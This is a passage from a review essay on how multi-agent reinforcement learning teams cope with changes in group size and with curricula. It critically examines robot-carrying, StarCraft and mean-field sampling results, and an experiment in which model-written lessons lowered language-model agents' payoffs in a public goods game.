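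The copying itself may explain this loss. When Takahagi and colleagues copied a single policy to all four members of a team, with no change in team size, the reward fell by 7.1%. In the example they plot, agents with their own policies had specialised in different parts of the assigned area, whereas the copies all covered it evenly. It also mattered which of the four policies they copied, even though all four came from the same successful team. This fits Long and colleagues' argument that success at one team size is not enough to identify the best agents for another.

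The 3.6% figure is measured against a fairly weak benchmark. A five-agent team that started from a copied policy and trained for another 20,000 episodes reached 161.4 points, and the shortfall against that score is 13%.

The fifth agent also added little, raising the number of objects collected by 11.7, while the first four had averaged 33.5 each. This was due more to the task than to the policy, because the grid and the number of objects stayed the same. Even in teams trained separately for each size, the fifth agent added only 6.1 objects.

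For teams of six and eight, Takahagi and colleagues show only maps of where the agents collected objects. The agents went to roughly the right regions, but the researchers give no scores to compare. Training a benchmark team would have taken many episodes because each agent can receive any of five instructions about where to work. The researchers estimate that a team of six would need about 223,000 episodes to have a 99% chance of encountering every combination of instructions, and a team of eight about 6.8 million.

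### Sixteen robots around one table

Lionar and Lee tested much larger increases with their table-carrying robots. They trained the policy with a curriculum. It first learned to approach and lift a table in teams of one to four, then to carry it in teams of two to four, and finally practised in teams of two to eight. They then tested the policy with larger tables and teams of up to 16, without training it further.

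| Robots carrying a large table | Tables delivered | Carrying time with every robot holding on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84.2% | 86.1% |
| 12 | 80.6% | 58.2% |
| 16 | 74.5% | 15.1% |

Measured by deliveries, the policy worked well with 16 robots, twice its largest training team. The success rate was about ten percentage points lower than with eight robots. Switching eight robots from ordinary tables to large ones lowered it more, by 13 points. But the 16 robots worked together differently. For 85% of the carrying time, at least one of them was not holding the table.

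Part of that change would occur even if each robot were just as reliable in the larger team, because 16 robots are less likely than eight to all hold on at once. If each robot holds the table independently with probability p, all n hold it with probability pⁿ. The result for eight robots implies that p is about 0.98. At that p, all 16 would have held the table 74% of the time, but they did so only 15% of the time. This implies that p fell to about 0.89, which means that nearly two of the 16 robots were not holding on at a typical moment.

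The likely reason is lack of space. Lionar and Lee report that the robots had not fully learned to fit into tight gaps around a crowded table. The large round table is 2.4 metres across, so each of 16 robots has about 47 centimetres of its 7.5-metre edge. In training, the robots got a higher reward for keeping their hands 40 to 60 centimetres apart. A robot that did so at this table would need about all of its space, leaving none for its elbows or its neighbours' mistakes.

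More robots can also make a task easier. When Lionar and Lee made the ordinary tables five times as heavy, teams of four delivered 3.5% of them, teams of six delivered 50.1% and teams of eight delivered 81.1%. Training had included all three team sizes, so this tested a new load rather than a new team size.

Training at the larger size does not guarantee a better result either. Lionar and Lee's comparison policies received no information about their teammates. One of them, trained with four robots, delivered 61.5% of tables when tested with eight. After five more days of training with eight robots, its success rate fell to 42.2% with eight robots and from 94.5% to 52.4% with four. However, all eight robots held the table together 82% of the time after the extra training, up from 27%. The robots may have learned to keep hold without learning to pull in the same direction, because the reward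 for moving the table counts only while every robot has both hands on it.

### Roles, strangers and sudden changes

Some researchers try to prepare agents for new team sizes by teaching them to divide up the work. In *CORD* (Matsuyama, Su and colleagues, 2025), a central controller observes the whole team and assigns each agent a role. During training, the agents earn extra reward when their roles depend on what teammates are doing and when the roles differ from one another. Matsuyama and colleagues trained the agents in teams of two to four to collect resources and defend a home base, then tested them in teams of five and six.

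The new sizes caused little trouble. Teams of five earned 183.4 points and teams of six earned 210.5, or 36.7 and 35.1 per agent. Without the extra rewards for roles, the scores were only about 4% lower. Unfamiliar teammates caused much more trouble. When built-in agents that CORD had never trained with took some of the places, the scores dropped to 139.2 and 166.3, or to 93.0 and 113.0 without the role rewards. Some of this drop may be because the built-in agents were less skilled. Still, it affects how to interpret the other tests, because nearly all of them enlarge a team with copies of agents it already has, while in most real groups a new member would be unfamiliar to the rest.

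Matsuyama and colleagues also compared seven methods in StarCraft, training each with three to seven units and testing it with eight. In two kinds of battle, CORD won 49% and 71% of the time, while the weakest method won 5% and 6%. All the methods could run with eight units and had trained on the same range of sizes, so meeting those two conditions was not enough to ensure good play. But the weakest method had also lagged behind the leaders in training, so the change in size cannot fully explain its low scores.

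*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that change their behaviour when something important happens, such as a sensor detecting a target, a door opening or a teammate dropping out. All agents share one policy. At each event, a central network uses every agent's observations to adjust the policy slightly for each agent, and the adjustment lasts until the next event.

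Büchi and colleagues tested the system on finding targets, spreading out to separate targets, pushing a package and playing football. In all four, it completed about as many tasks at new team sizes as at the sizes used in training, while the other methods either stayed at a lower level or got worse. It also recovered when they removed an agent mid-game, which had not happened in any training game.

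It is less clear why the system works at new sizes, because Büchi and colleagues removed its components one at a time only at the training sizes. In those tests, letting the central network act only at the start of each game reduced the completion rate on the spreading-out task from 98.0% to 85.6%, because several agents went for the same targets. This problem would probably be worse in a larger team. The system also needs a person to define the events in advance. Its central network must receive observations from every agent, as must CORD's controller, and this becomes harder as a team grows.

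### Learning from a sample of the team

These experiments cover particular games. Theorists have also studied when a policy learned with a few agents must be good for many. The idea resembles opinion polling, where accuracy depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a system with one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n interchangeable local agents, such as warehouse robots. They all work to maximize one reward:

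r = r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/n) × Σ_i r_l(s_i, s_g, a_i).

The first term depends on the global agent's state s_g and action a_g. The second term averages over the local agents, where s_i and a_i are the state and action of agent i.

During learning, the algorithm picks k of the n local agents and estimates Q-values for this smaller system. When the full team acts, the global agent draws k local agents at random at every step and chooses its action as if they were the whole team. Each local agent likewise draws k − 1 others. Because the agents draw again at each step, one unrepresentative sample cannot skew an agent's choices for a whole episode.

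Anand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount whose upper bound shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the sample size. The bound does not include n, the size of the full team. The proof shows that errors in the Q-values are at most proportional to how much the sample differs from the full team in the way agents are spread over states and actions. That difference shrinks as it does in a poll, where halving the error takes a sample four times as large. If half of a very large team is idle, a random sample of 25 agents will typically misjudge the idle share by 10 percentage points, a sample of 100 by 5 and a sample of 400 by 2.5.

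Using a small sample of agents greatly reduces the computing needed. Since the local agents are interchangeable, the algorithm only has to track how many of them are in each combination of state and action. With z combinations, the table of Q-values grows roughly as k^z for a sample of k agents, instead of n^z for all n agents. With four combinations, sampling ten of 1,000 agents reduces that term from a trillion to 10,000.

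Anand and colleagues also highlight the case where the sample size k is proportional to the logarithm of n, the number of agents. The running time then grows far more slowly than n, but the guarantee also improves slowly. Going from a thousand agents to a million doubles the logarithm and shrinks the bound by only about 30%. Because the bound leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors, it gives the rate at which the gap closes but not how large the gap is for a sample of, say, 25.

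The theorem requires strong assumptions. States and actions must be finite, though an extension relaxes this, and rewards must be bounded. The agents must be interchangeable, although a designer can include an agent's type in its state. The most important assumption for physical teams is that what happens to a local agent depends only on its own state and action and on the state of the global agent. Two robots in this model cannot block each other in a corridor or compete for space on a table, so the guarantee does not cover crowding, which caused problems in several of the experiments.

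A summary of the team can fail in Food Collection, because an agent needs to know which locations are still free and cannot work this out from its neighbours' average action. The mean-field method covered only 8% of locations with 24 agents, which Long and colleagues attribute to its reliance on local averages. Anand and colleagues' algorithm keeps more information than an average, but it also represents the other agents as a group rather than as individuals with particular destinations.

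Where the theorem's assumptions hold, a designer could train with k agents and go straight to n, with no stages in between. But the k agents must be a fair sample of the larger game, facing the same conditions as the full team. An early stage with three agents on an almost empty map does not meet that requirement if the target game puts thirty on the same map.

Later work extends the approach to harder settings. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) assumes that the global agent can never observe more than k local agents at a time and that local agents cannot observe one another. Its algorithm alternately improves the global agent's policy and the local policy, holding the other fixed. It reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, a point where neither policy can gain much by changing alone, and the approximation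 error again shrinks roughly as 1/√k. This guarantee is weaker than the earlier one because such a point can be far from the best outcome. In the stag hunt, for example, everyone hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium, though all would do better hunting stag. *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies sampling to agents that differ from one another and interact more with some neighbours than with others.

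### Skill without temptation

In nearly all of these games, an agent that helps the team also helps itself. The theorems also assume that all the agents try to maximize a single shared reward, which rules out the public goods game and other social dilemmas.

Grassland comes closest to a conflict of interest within a group, because every sheep keeps its own reward. But when a sheep eats some grass, new grass appears elsewhere at once, so a greedy sheep does no lasting damage. If the grass grew back more slowly after heavy grazing, the sheep would have a reason to hold back, and researchers could measure whether sheep that learned to hold back in a flock of three still did so in a flock of 24.

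The table-carrying robots had no reason to slack off during training, because they earned the reward for moving the table only if all of them held it. But in the tests with 16 robots, most tables arrived even though some robots were usually not holding on, so a team that size can evidently succeed with a few idle members. If the robots kept learning in such a team, and were rewarded for delivery but individually penalized for effort, each could gain by letting the others carry the table.

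## Is a smaller group always the easier stage, and who decides the order?

Lionar and Lee's robots delivered heavy tables far more reliably in teams of eight than in teams of four, so a curriculum that started small would begin that task at its hardest. Most curricula that grow a team assume that smaller teams are easier. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum*, Zhao, Li and Pajarinen (2022) tested this assumption in one game where it holds and another where it fails. They also replaced the hand-set schedule with a teacher, a program that chooses group sizes during training based on the agents' results.

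### Two games that pull in opposite directions

In the XOR game, N players each pick one of N actions, and the team scores only if all the choices are different. Of the N^N possible combinations, N! have no repeats, so players who choose at random succeed with probability

N! / N^N.

The chance of success is 0.5 for two players and 0.00036 for ten, or about one success in 2,760 attempts. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to learn from. Two beginners succeed almost at once, but ten may play thousands of rounds before their first success.

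In the landmark game, agents try to cover eight landmarks, however many agents play. At each time step, Zhao and colleagues gave the team one point per covered landmark if it covered at least four, and nothing otherwise, so a team of three could never earn a reward. Suppose an agent moving at random has a 10% chance of being on a landmark at any moment, and ignore the chance that two agents share one. Four agents would then earn a reward 0.01% of the time, eight agents 0.5% and sixteen agents about 7%.

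Whether a smaller group is easier therefore depends on what else changes with its size. In Long and colleagues' Food Collection, the number of food locations grew with the number of agents, and starting small worked well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also started small in *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*. They increased the number of entities in a landmark game during training and reached 98% coverage with 100 agents. Their algorithm adapted other settings automatically, but the number of agents followed a preset rule, either growing by one or doubling.

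### How a self-paced teacher chooses group sizes

Zhao and colleagues adapted self-paced reinforcement learning, a method for single agents, to control the number of agents. The teacher keeps a probability distribution over group sizes and repeats four steps:

1. It draws a group size for each episode in a batch. The agents play these episodes and update their policy.
2. It compares the average return (the total reward in an episode) with a threshold.
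3. If the average is below the threshold, it makes the sizes with higher returns more likely.
4. If the average has reached the threshold, it moves the distribution towards the target size, as long as the expected return stays above the threshold.

Each move has a limit: the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one cannot exceed a fixed value ε. In step 3, the teacher looks for the new distribution that maximizes

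(1/M) × Σ_i [p_new(n_i) / p_old(n_i)] × V(n_i), subject to KL(p_new ‖ p_old) ≤ ε,

where M is the number of episodes, n_i is the group size in episode i and V(n_i) is the expected return at that size. The ratio lets the teacher reuse old episodes to judge a new distribution. If the new distribution would draw a size twice as often, episodes of that size count double.

Suppose the teacher has been drawing teams of 6, 8 and 10 equally often, with average returns of 0, 10 and 40. Changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would raise the overall average from 16.7 to 23. The KL divergence of this change is about 0.07, so a limit of 0.1 would allow it, while a limit of 0.05 would require a smaller change. The limit stops the teacher from suddenly giving the agents group sizes they have hardly practised.

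People still set the range of group sizes and the threshold. Zhao and colleagues usually set the threshold at the return they expected in the target game. In the landmark game, the threshold was 50.

### Why a high return can mislead the teacher

A teacher that chooses games by their returns may pick ones that are too easy to teach anything. With enough agents in the landmark game, even random movement earns the maximum reward. The learning algorithm strengthens actions that turn out better than expected, and here none do, so the policy doesn't change.

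Credit is also harder to assign in a large team. If twenty agents cover all eight landmarks, at least twelve of them are unnecessary but still earn the full reward.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the return in step 3 with the squared error of the critic, the network that predicts future reward. For group size n, the measure is

LP(n) = ½ × average of (R − V(s))²,

where V(s) is the critic's prediction in state s and R is the return that followed. When the agents' policy changes, the old predictions stop fitting and the error grows. If a team always earns 50 and the critic predicts 50, the error is zero, so the teacher has no reason to choose that size again. The error also draws on every step of play, while the return gives only one number per episode, so the estimate is less noisy.

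However, the critic's error reflects luck as well as progress. In a one-move game that the team wins with probability p, the best possible prediction is p, which still leaves an average squared error of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the team wins half the time, 0.09 when it wins 90% of the time and zero when it always wins or always loses. The teacher would therefore favour evenly balanced games even if the agents had stopped learning. That is often a reasonable choice, but it does not track progress. The error also cannot guide the choice of group size if no size has produced any reward yet, because the critic soon learns to predict zero everywhere.

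### Results on landmarks, XOR and StarCraft

Zhao and colleagues compared five training methods, all using MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. The target games were landmarks with 8 agents, XOR with 10 players, and a 5-against-5 StarCraft battle in which the team's only reward was 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

| Group sizes during training | Landmarks | XOR | StarCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target size only | Learned nothing | Learned nothing | Learned nothing |
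| Steady change | Few to many: learned nothing | Few to many: solved it, slowly | Many to few: learned, but did worse than self-paced |
| Random | Did well | Learned nothing | Learned, but did worse than self-paced |
| Self-paced, by return | Did well | Solved it faster | Did best |
| Self-paced, by critic's error | Did well, sooner | Solved it faster | Did best, sooner |

The few-to-many schedule failed on landmarks because its early teams were even less likely to earn a reward than the target team. Random sampling worked there because it favoured large teams. It drew team sizes from a bell curve centred on 8 with a minimum of 6, which raised the average to about 11. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this gave random sampling the benefit of human knowledge. Without that knowledge, the teacher that used the critic's error also moved quickly to larger teams, then began returning to 8 agents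 while the return-based teacher was still exploring.

In the XOR game, random sampling failed even though it favoured small groups, which should have helped. The few-to-many schedule found the solution, though its training was unstable. Including easy games was not enough here, and the order seems to have mattered.

The StarCraft schedule started with as many as 15 units. Zhao and colleagues suggest it fell behind because credit was hard to assign in such large teams, but they did not test this explanation separately.

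These results are good evidence that starting small can fail, but weaker evidence that a curriculum needs an automatic teacher, because the only steady schedule tested on landmarks went in the wrong direction. Random sampling did well with large teams, so a schedule that began large and shrank to 8 might also have worked. The teacher's clearest advantage is that nobody has to know the right direction in advance.

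### Progress on which task?

An agent can also make rapid progress on a stage that doesn't help with the target game. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) splits the value of training on a task into three parts: the improvement on the task itself, the immediate effect on other tasks, and the effect on how well the agent learns later. Recent progress estimates only the first part, and it comes from an earlier version of the agent. If only the target game counts, all of an earlier stage's value comes from the other two parts.

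To fix this, they ask a language model before training starts which tasks are likely to help with which others. The teacher then combines these judgements with measured progress. They tested this on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival game with a single agent. The gains were largest when they aimed the curriculum at a single difficult goal, and some of these were goals on which a teacher guided by progress alone had almost no success. When all the goals counted, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions.

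*Towards Skilled Population Curriculum for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) rewards the teacher directly for the agents' return in the target game. The teacher is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options, here tasks with different team sizes, and learns which ones bring the most reward. Because the same task can help at one point in training and be useless later, the teacher also receives a summary of the agents' current policy. But if rewards in the target game are rare, every task will seem equally useless until the team first earns a reward there.

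Bandit teachers can also fail when tasks interfere with each other. Diaz, Paull and Tacchetti (2024), in *Rethinking Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning through the Cooperative Mechanics of Experience*, studied this by treating each task as a player in a cooperative game. A sequence's score is the agent's performance after training on it, and a task's value is the average change in score from adding it to the end of a sequence. Total training time is fixed, so adding a task leaves less time for the others. If A and B are the only tasks, and B raises the score by 0.5 when it follows A but by only 0.1 when it comes first, B's value is 0.3.

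One of their tests used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with five possible training opponents. The agent received a reward for finishing with more points than its opponent, not for cooperating. The best training opponent was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move. Training against it alone prepared the agent for all five opponents, including one that always defects. The most useful training opponent can therefore differ from the opponent in the target game.

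A bandit teacher failed both in this game and in a single-agent navigation task, and Diaz and colleagues found negative interactions between the training tasks in both. In most of their tests, drawing tasks at random in proportion to their value also failed, while presenting them in an order based on value worked. This is evidence that order matters, but finding the values takes a lot of computation. Five opponents can form 325 sequences and ten can form almost 10 million, and each sequence needs its own training run. Diaz and colleagues present the method as a way to understand curricula rather than as a practical teacher.

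### Difficulty labels, thresholds and scores

A simpler teacher moves the agents to the next stage once they succeed often enough. In *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the team the same size and varied the strength of StarCraft's built-in opponent, which has ten levels. The opponent gets stronger when the team's recent win rate is high, steady and rising, and the required win rate never exceeds 75%. If results fall far enough, the opponent gets weaker again.

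On one very hard map, the full method won 40% of battles, about 30 percentage points more than the same basic algorithm with a fixed opponent. But the full method also included a new way of assigning credit, which matters because each promotion to a harder opponent can upset what the agents have learned. On a map with eight units against nine, the full method won about 80% of battles with the new credit assignment and about 68% without it. Jin and colleagues did not compare their schedule with a random order of opponents.

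The opponent levels may not be in order of difficulty. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, trained agents from scratch against levels 5 and 7 on three maps and found that level 5 was harder, probably because the game's developers designed the levels for human players. Jin and colleagues started training at level 5 and used level 7 as the default. They used a different learning algorithm, but if the same reversal applied to their agents, their curriculum began with a harder opponent than the default one.

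Ebadulla, Hindlatti and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Based Complexity Metrics for Multi-Agent Curriculum Learning*, tried to calculate difficulty from the way agents interact. Their score is

C = 0.4H + 0.3I + 0.3O.

H is the entropy of encounters between agents. It is higher when many different pairs come close and the encounters are spread evenly among them. I is interference, equal to 1/(1 + 2d), where d is the average distance between an agent and its nearest neighbour. O measures competition for goals and rises when agents outnumber goals. If there are three agents and each pair meets equally often, H is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. If d is also 0.5 and there are two fully shared goals, I and O are both 0.5, and the total score is about 0.93.

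Across 15 tasks, the score had a correlation of 0.952 with difficulty, compared with 0.412 (not statistically significant) for simple ordering by settings such as the number of agents. But Ebadulla and colleagues used the same difficulty rankings to choose the formula's weights, which favours their score. They also defined difficulty by how badly randomly acting agents performed, and a game in which random players do badly may still be easy to learn. The score also leaves out the reward rule. In Zhao and colleagues' landmark game, the score would be higher for sixteen agents than for eight because agents would outnumber landmarks, although the larger team is much more likely to earn a reward.

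Agents moved to the next task after reaching a 60% success rate or after 300 episodes. In MultiWalker, where two-legged robots carry a package together, this curriculum ended with a reward of −3.39, compared with −190.58 for random order. The size of the gap is convincing, but Ebadulla and colleagues call it a 56-fold improvement, and that ratio has no clear meaning because adding a constant to both rewards would change it.

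Their results on the landmark tasks are mixed. Agents got through 93% of the tasks when the complexity score set the order, 53% when the number of agents did, and none with random sampling. Yet ordering by the number of agents gave the best final reward, −5.2, compared with −7.4 for the complexity score and −9.6 for random sampling. Ebadulla and colleagues do not say whether all three rewards came from the same task.

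### Language models as teachers

A language model can use information that is hard to put into a formula, such as the fact that faster cars need more space between them. In *CRAFT* (2025), a language model writes several curricula for a team of robots and then refines them into one. Its instructions limit the curriculum to five tasks and require the last to match the final goal.

*cMALC-D* (Satheesh, Powell and Wei, 2025) trains agents to control traffic lights, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, throughout. The model receives the most recent traffic settings and the agents' scores, then proposes the next settings, such as the cars' top speed, length and braking. If its proposals become too similar, the program blends the latest one with a randomly chosen earlier one.

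Pantè and colleagues use video instead. After each stage, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images or video) receives a recording of one StarCraft battle, the team's win rate and a list of earlier stages. It then picks the next difficulty level and map, with maps ranging from 2 to 27 units. Each curriculum has 16 stages of 10 million steps. The agents then train for another 10 million steps on a map that no curriculum included.

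The table compares these teachers, and the complexity score, with random order.

| Teacher | Test | Measure | Chosen order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity score | MultiWalker | Reward | −3.39 | −190.58 |
| Complexity score | Landmarks | Reward | −7.4 | −9.6 |
| Language model | Traffic, Jinan 1×3 | Reward | 29.01 | 27.55 |
| Language model | Traffic, Hangzhou | Reward | 172.87 | 168.53 |
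| Language model | Traffic, Jinan 3×4 | Reward | 116.57 | 112.38 |
| Vision-language model | 10 Marines against 11 | Win rate | 53% | 49% |
| Vision-language model | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | Win rate | 84% | 0% |
| Vision-language model | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | Win rate | 76% | 59% |

In the traffic tests, the language model's order raised the reward by 3 to 5% over random order, but random order was sometimes a weak baseline. On the larger Jinan map, agents that trained on a single setting, with no curriculum, scored 115.77. Agents that followed the language model's order scored only 0.8 higher, well within the variation between runs. In Hangzhou, a self-paced method without a language model did as well as the language model's order, with a reward of 172.90.

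The StarCraft gains were much larger on two of the three maps, and the video appears to be responsible for them. When Pantè and colleagues gave the model only text, the win rate fell from 84% to zero on one map and from 76% to 21% on another. A win rate can also hide progress. In their example, one team was winning only about 10% of its battles, mostly because time ran out, but its units had learned to shoot, retreat and shoot again while staying in formation. The model chose the same map for another stage, and the win rate rose to about 50%.

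When two teachers chose maps by scores based on the agents' rewards and value estimates, the agents won at most 4% of battles on the unseen maps. One of these scores uses the critic's errors, as Zhao and colleagues' teacher does, but in a different form and without a target game to return to. Satheesh and colleagues also argue that such estimates are unreliable with many agents, especially early in training. The critic's error may therefore work better for adjusting one setting, such as group size, than for choosing among very different battles.

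Training from scratch with the best known settings for each map still beat the video-guided curriculum on two of the three maps, but finding those settings took about 17 billion steps per map, roughly a hundred times as many as the whole curriculum. The vision-language model took about 1% of the computing time.

A random curriculum differs from a chosen one in its contents as well as its order. About 70% of the random stages in StarCraft involved Marines, while the vision-language model's curricula included them only in the first stage. Teams trained on the model's curricula therefore had more practice with the units in the two maps where they gained most. This extra practice can't fully explain the gain, because the text-only model also mostly avoided Marines and its teams did badly on both maps. The gain could still come from choosing better maps, or from repeating the right ones, rather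 than from a better order. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train agents on the same stages in a shuffled order, a control that already exists for language-model agents.

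## What happened when language models were taught to cooperate through a sequence of games?

Madmoun and Lahlou used a shuffled order as one of the controls in their experiment with written lessons. Four language models played three short games about cooperation and then a longer one about sharing money. In the last game, they did 27.4% worse than agents that had played nothing beforehand, and this drop looks real. The proposed explanation, that the early games taught the agents to expect betrayal, accounts for only part of it.

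### Three short games and a long one

The full curriculum had four stages:

1. Two agents play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.
2. Four agents play three rounds of the four-player version.
3. Four agents play a short public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6.
4. In the target game, four agents play the same public goods game for ten rounds, with a punishment phase after each round's contributions.

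The first stage was meant to teach reciprocity, the second to introduce a larger group, and the third to introduce contributions. The number of players increased only between the first and second stages, and the later steps changed the rules.

The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 and well behind current models. Madmoun and Lahlou randomly assigned them to seats in each trial and ran them at a temperature of 0.7, which makes replies partly random. In each prompt, they told the agent to maximize its own score and to write out its reasoning before giving a move.

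After every game except the last, Claude Opus 4.1 received a summary with the cooperation rate, the average payoff, the trend over the rounds and any earlier lessons. It then wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which went at the top of every agent's prompt for the next game. The lessons accumulated, so agents in the full curriculum began the target game with three lessons.

The experiment had four conditions of 30 trials each. The control group went straight to the target game. The "direct precursor" group played only the short public goods game first. Another group followed the full curriculum, and the "scrambled" group played early games in a different order.

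| Condition | Average payoff in the target game | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 211.7 | – |
| Direct precursor | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Scrambled | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 | −27.4% |

With 30 trials per condition, a difference between two averages is hard to attribute to chance if it exceeds about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely single trials vary). Given how much the trials varied, chance could explain the 12.7 tokens lost after the direct precursor, but not easily the 58.1 tokens lost after the full curriculum. It is less clear whether chance explains the scrambled group's result.

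The scrambled group is also the only evidence on whether order mattered. It earned 28.4 tokens more than the full-curriculum group, perhaps because the "logical" order was harmful, or perhaps because the scrambled group received fewer lessons. One published example of an agent's reasoning in the scrambled condition labels the target game as stage 3, whereas it was stage 4 in the full curriculum. If the label is right, the scrambled group played one game fewer and received one lesson fewer. Payoffs would then fall with each added lesson, from 211.7 tokens with none to 199.0 with one, 182.0 with two and 153.6 with three, which would be a simpler explanation than any effect of order.

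### Where the tokens went

The rules of the target game put a limit on what low contributions can explain. Each contributed token is a net gain of 0.6 for the group, and each token spent on punishment destroys 4, since the target loses 3 as well. Over ten rounds, the average payoff per player is therefore

200 + 6c − 40s,

where c is the average contribution per player per round and s is the average amount each player spends on punishment per round. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each player gets 320. If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, each gets 200.

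So free-riding alone can't push the average below 200, and any lower average must involve punishment. Groups from the full curriculum lost at least 46.4 tokens per player to punishment, which means they spent at least 1.16 tokens per player per round on punishing others. The true amount was higher if they contributed anything. The scrambled groups lost at least 18 tokens per player.

This also means that short-term rationality can't explain the result. Perfectly selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last round would never spend tokens to punish anyone. They would contribute nothing and earn 200 tokens each, 46 more than the agents from the full curriculum did. Madmoun and Lahlou concluded in one version of their abstract that optimizing for "short-term rationality" can undermine cooperation, but the phrase doesn't appear in the abstract in the conference proceedings.

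The control group may have punished just as much as the groups from the full curriculum, so we can't conclude that the curriculum made agents more punitive. In one control trial, a Qwen agent noted in the last round that contributions had averaged about 12 tokens and that others had punished it heavily although it gave about as much as everyone else. If that trial was typical, each control player would have earned 272 tokens without punishment. The actual average was 211.7, so each would have lost about 60 tokens to punishment. Groups from the full curriculum would have lost the same 60 tokens if they contributed about 2.3 tokens per round. In that case, the curriculum would have left the amount of punishment unchanged but reduced contributions, and with them the gains that had offset the losses from punishment.

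The control group kept contributing the most, the full-curriculum group's contributions fell fastest, and the gap widened as the game went on. Pessimism about contributing could therefore explain much of the difference between the groups, but it cannot explain why payoffs ended up below 200.

Agents told to maximize their own score can have a reason to punish even when it harms the group. Each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so a punisher who spends one token gets it back if the target later contributes 2.5 more tokens in total. The group breaks even only if the target contributes about 6.7 more. Between those two figures, punishment raises the punisher's score but lowers the group's total. In the last round, punishment can't raise the punisher's score because there are no later contributions.

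It is doubtful that punishment raises contributions among language models at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people from an earlier experiment on a four-person, ten-round public goods game. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens among people, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among models of different sizes. The models also did not reliably target free-riders. Higher contributors sometimes received more punishment, though this reversed in a model with 32 billion parameters.

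The Qwen agent in the control trial responded to undeserved punishment by contributing nothing in the last round. If that response is common, the punishment phase mostly destroys tokens. People have the same problem in a milder form. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) lists several human studies in which the costs of punishment outweighed the gains from higher contributions.

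### What the lessons told the agents

Madmoun and Lahlou published three lessons from the first trial of the full curriculum. After the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Opus wrote that players in such a short game tend to cooperate early and defect at the end. It added that reputations have no time to form, so an agent should either cooperate unconditionally and accept some exploitation, or defect from the first round.

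Opus drew a more pessimistic second lesson from a three-round game in which all four players cooperated at first and all defected in round three. It concluded that the dominant strategy was to defect from the first round, reasoning that four players cannot coordinate punishment of a defector in only three rounds. After the public goods game, where cooperation dropped from 50% to zero after round one, Opus wrote that immediate defection is optimal without punishment or communication, and that a single defection sets off an irreversible collapse.

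The advice to defect at once was poor even for the games it came from. In the four-player prisoner's dilemma, if everyone cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third, each player earns 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 points. A lone player who defects in round one earns 15, and if everyone defects in the remaining two rounds, that player's total is 15 + 3 + 3, also 21. Defecting early therefore gains nothing, and because all four agents received the same advice, they could all be expected to follow it and earn only 9 each. The same holds in the two-player game, where either plan earns 7 points and each player earns 3 if both defect throughout.

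The three lessons also came with conditions that the target game did not meet, so an attentive reader could have disregarded them. Two were about three-round games, but the target game had ten rounds. The third applied only to games without punishment or communication, and the target game had punishment.

Some of the lessons' pessimism may have come from the instructions for writing them. Madmoun and Lahlou gave Opus three sample lessons to show how specific it should be. According to one, silent cooperation works in two-player games but fails in groups of three or more, so Opus had a pessimistic conclusion about larger groups in its prompt before it received any results. The instructions also asked for concrete principles for future games, though three rounds of play provide little evidence for them.

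To explain the loss, Madmoun and Lahlou coded the agents' written reasoning and attributed 62% of the failures to what they call "learned pessimism": after cooperation broke down in earlier games, agents assumed it would break down in the next one. They also describe agents that applied a lesson to a game it did not fit, and agents that defected in the final round. Final-round defection was common in every condition, including control, so it cannot explain much of the difference between them. Its effect on payoffs is also small, since each player loses only 12 tokens even if a group goes from full contributions to none in the last round.

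Some of the quoted reasoning does not support the diagnosis. Madmoun and Lahlou's example of a misapplied lesson comes from a Qwen agent in the direct precursor group, which decided against spending 10 tokens to take 30 from the lowest contributor. They read this as an overgeneralised lesson about the fragility of cooperation, but the agent cited only the cost and said it might punish in later rounds. The group had also not given up on cooperation, since contributions in that round averaged 13 tokens out of 20.

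When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the strategic lessons with neutral ones, the average payoff rose by 97.5 tokens to 251.1. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that the content of the strategic lessons, rather than the extra text in the prompt, had lowered the payoff.

Yet the neutral lessons also beat the control group, by 39.4 tokens, although a bland text should not help agents more than no text. Perhaps any mention of earlier games makes an agent think of the others as long-term partners, or averages in this game can differ by 40 tokens for reasons unrelated to the lessons. If the second explanation is right, the scrambled group's loss of 29.7 tokens means little, and even the full curriculum's 58.1 looks less secure than the standard deviations suggest.

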